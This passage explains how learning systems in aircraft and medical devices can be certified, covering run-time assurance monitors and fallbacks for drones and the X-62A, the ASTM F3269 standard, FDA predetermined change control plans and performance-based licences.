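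Suppose a fixed-wing delivery drone must stay inside its permitted area. A neural network plans the route, and the fallback is a level turn at a fixed bank angle. The radius of that turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the airspeed, *φ* is the bank angle and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

If the drone is flying straight at the boundary, it moves one turning radius closer before it is flying parallel. It also covers a distance of *vt* before the turn begins, where *t* is the total delay for sensing the danger, switching controllers and rolling into the bank. With a margin *m* for errors in its measured position, the monitor must switch at a distance of

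*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*) + *m*

At 30 metres a second, with a one-second delay, a 45-degree bank and a 10-metre margin, this distance is 30 + 92 + 10 = 132 metres. At 60 metres a second it is 437 metres, more than three times as far, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed.

A fixed threshold of 132 metres would waste space, because a drone approaching the boundary at 30 degrees needs only about 37 metres. On a square site one kilometre across, the fixed threshold would confine the neural network to 54% of the area, and the faster drone's threshold would confine it to less than 2%. A monitor that recalculated the distance from the drone's current speed and heading would waste much less.

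The formula also assumes still air. In a wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the boundary, a drone that began its fallback at 132 metres would end up more than 50 metres outside. Either the monitor has to allow for the wind, or the licence has to rule out flying in it.

This design can make a demanding safety target much easier to support. Suppose the neural network heads for the boundary once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail once in a million such approaches. If the two failures are independent, the drone will cross the boundary once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers could support the network's rate with 3,000 hours in which it never headed for the boundary. Supporting the rate for the monitor and fallback would take 3 million simulated approaches without a failure, which a computer could run in under four days at a tenth of a second each. The monitor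 and fallback are also short programs with precise specifications, so DO-178C suits them.

The weak point is that the monitor may not be independent of the network. If both use the same satellite receiver, one false position could send the drone towards the boundary and also prevent the monitor from detecting the approach.

### The aviation standard

The standards body ASTM first published F3269, an aviation standard for this design, in 2017. The current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems…* (2021). ASTM wrote it with drones in mind. The untrusted part can be anything that has not been through accepted aviation design assurance, including a neural network or a component made for cars.

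The standard distinguishes the limit that the aircraft must not break from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the drone example, the limit is the boundary and the threshold is the line 132 metres inside it. The fallback takes over when the drone crosses that line, and the run-time assurance has failed if the drone crosses the boundary.

Certification remains just as strict. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor, switch and fallback need the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If a failure of the neural network could be catastrophic, the parts that guard against it must meet Level A. Certification takes less work because it covers small, simple programs instead of a large, obscure one.

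Designers must also work out the system's coverage by identifying the conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble and those in which a fallback can deal with it. The aircraft may operate only where the two overlap. For example, the drone needs about 183 metres of clear space to one side to turn back. Between rows of tall buildings 100 metres apart, its monitor might detect every danger, but the turn would not be safe. The drone would have to stay out of such streets or carry another fallback, perhaps a parachute.

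One of the standard's aims is to let developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. This is useful for a learning system, whose parameters may change constantly. But the certified parts can still depend on what the untrusted function does. If an update raised the drone's cruising speed from 30 to 35 metres a second, the switching distance would grow to 170 metres, and a monitor with a fixed 132-metre threshold would act too late. Someone has to check either every update or everything the system could learn, to make sure the monitor's assumptions stay true.

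ASTM's example of the design is an automatic system on some US Air Force F-16s that prevents them from hitting the ground. When a crash is imminent, the system takes control, flies the aircraft clear and hands control back to the pilot. The untrusted function here is the pilot. ASTM counts a pilot's licence as "a form of pedigree" but notes that a pilot can still become disoriented or incapacitated. Licensing and certified limits therefore already work together, because the automatic system protects a pilot licensed for general competence against one deadly failure that no examination can rule out.

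### Flight tests on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental flight software. AI first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, and that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, and it is hard to imagine a team fully certifying each revision by process before the next take-off. The tests ended in mock dogfights in which, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

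The engineers could change the AI so quickly because other protections stayed in place. A safety pilot was on board to take over. DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the early flights had differed in some ways from the simulations. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes how the test aircraft also limits experiments to a reduced range of flight conditions. If the aircraft exceeds certain limits, "safety trips" switch off the experimental controller and restore the F-16's ordinary handling. This resembles Simplex with a human pilot as the last fallback, so the flights don't show that the automatic protections would have been enough on their own.

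Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested an automatic system called Guardrails on the same aircraft in September 2024. A human pilot played the part of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails blends the two sources of commands, where Simplex would switch between them:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × fallback's command

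The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its fallback, a level 180-degree turn, from its present position. The closer that turn would come to a limit, the larger *λ* becomes. It is almost zero when the aircraft is far from any limit and reaches one at the edge, where the fallback has full control.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to push the jet through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet, but the jet stayed between them. In another, the pilot commanded a roll towards forbidden airspace for about 25 seconds while the jet flew along the edge of that airspace. The longest test lasted ten minutes and combined a boundary, an altitude floor and an acceleration limit. The pilot repeatedly tried to break all three.

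Despite the perfect score, the jet slightly exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit several times. Guardrails had capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft's actual response overshot what the simple model predicted. Under the ASTM standard, breaking a safety bound is a failure, so a finished product would have to cap the command below the true limit. The jet also bounced gently up and down when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, and Guardrails intervened earlier there than it needed to. Stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

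These tests are good evidence that the design can work on a real fighter, but they provide little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the 14 test points had been random, independent trials, they would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. No AI flew the aircraft in these tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) paired similar protection with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

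### What a monitor can't enforce

A monitor can enforce a rule only if engineers can express the rule in terms of something the monitor can reliably sense. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives an easy case and a hard one. A factory robot must not hit people, so its monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest object a laser detects. A driverless car may need to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal can't distinguish them. Stopping for everything would make the car useless. A camera image contains the necessary information, but extracting it takes another neural network, which is the kind of component the monitor was supposed to check.

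Many qualities an examiner looks for are even harder to turn into limits. A monitor on a prescribing system could block an excessive dose, but it would have to make its own diagnosis to catch a wrong one.

A safe fallback must also exist. Engineers often propose adaptive control for damaged aircraft, because it might learn to fly with part of a wing missing. But a fallback designed for an intact aircraft might be the wrong controller to switch to, so the system would have to disable its own safeguard at the right moment. Rushby thinks that an automatic switch to disable it would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. Rushby sees more promise in using adaptive control to make an undamaged aircraft fly more efficiently. The certified controllers would then have to be safe but wouldn't have to perform well, which should make them cheaper to develop.

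False alarms are a problem too. If a drone heads for danger on one flight in 10,000 and its monitor intervenes needlessly on one in 100, about 99% of the interventions would be false alarms, each of which might prevent a delivery. For a car, braking hard needlessly could cause a crash. The ASTM standard recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and preventing rapid switching back and forth, but designers still have to balance the risk of intervening too often against the risk of intervening too late.

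### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Run-time assurance limits what a system can do but does not settle whether a new version is any better than the old one. The FDA has a method for that in medical devices. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device that uses AI, it can include a "predetermined change control plan". If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan…* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts:

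- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact

The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have used such a plan to retrain it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of patients without it who test negative). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also had to show that the new version was not significantly worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

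*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* explains that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Fibresolve's developers could not use a plan for retraining it on lung scarring to start selling it as a test for lung cancer, however accurate it proved, because that would be a new intended use. A learned system can therefore move from one tested version to the next under a plan, but a plan suits a system that keeps learning in use much less well.

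The FDA guidance is not binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a manufacturer that changes an approved device can skip the usual supplementary application only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The guidance includes a flowchart, example scenarios and an explanation of when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* by the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025).

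The manufacturer normally runs the tests itself, so the reliability of the results depends heavily on how strict the protocol is. Suppose an inadequate retrained model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a company tests ten such models and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a second test on new patients.

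Small losses can also add up. If a rule allowed each version to be two percentage points less accurate than the one before, five updates could reduce accuracy by ten points without breaking it. Fibresolve's plan prevents this for overall accuracy, because every version must meet the original targets. For groups of patients, the comparison is with the previous version, so a gradual decline within a group would be harder to catch.

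Most manufacturers do not use these plans. A study of AI-enabled devices between 2023 and 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues treats the low uptake as a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. One reason may be that companies have to predict future changes and design the tests before the first version is on sale. Wider adoption is still possible, as an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for national agencies that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

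Generative AI may be harder to fit into a plan because its possible outputs vary so much that a fixed test covers a smaller share of them. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards.

### What is left for a licence

| Method | What is fixed | What may vary | Who checks | What happens after a change |
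|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time assurance | The limits, monitor, switch and fallback | The untrusted controller, possibly during use | The authority approves the fixed parts; the monitor checks behaviour in use | The certified parts keep their approval if their assumptions still hold |
| Predetermined change control plan | The intended use, the permitted types of change and the tests | The model, from one version to the next | The FDA reviews the plan; the manufacturer tests each version | A version that passes can go into use; a change outside the plan may need a new application |
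| Licence based on performance | The tasks and conditions, and often the software version | The operating envelope, as evidence accumulates | An examiner before use; the authority through the operating record | The system needs re-licensing, at least for the tasks the change could affect |

Run-time assurance keeps a system within certified limits, but the licence has to cover how well the system does its work. A drone that never crosses its boundary may still deliver parcels to the wrong houses. Approving a change plan in advance doesn't establish how well the authorised versions work in conditions that the tests didn't represent.

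The three methods can work together on one machine. An authority could certify the drone's boundary monitor and its fallback turn, approve a plan for retraining the route planner every month, and license the drone for suburban deliveries in light wind. The monitor could enforce some of the licence's terms by sending the drone home if the wind became too strong. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose a broader version, in which a system checks during use whether it is still within the bounds for which it was certified. For example, it could detect that a sensor meant to report 20 times a second has slowed to ten.

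The monitor would also produce performance evidence for the licence, because each intervention is a recorded near miss. Suppose 100 drones each fly 1,000 hours a year, and the monitor intervenes once in every 1,000 flight hours. The authority would have about eight interventions a month to examine. If drones crossed the boundary only once in a billion hours, it would wait an average of 10,000 years to see a crossing. If a retrained route planner tripled the intervention rate, the authority would see about 25 a month. It could then narrow the licence or require a return to the previous planner before any drone had left its permitted area.
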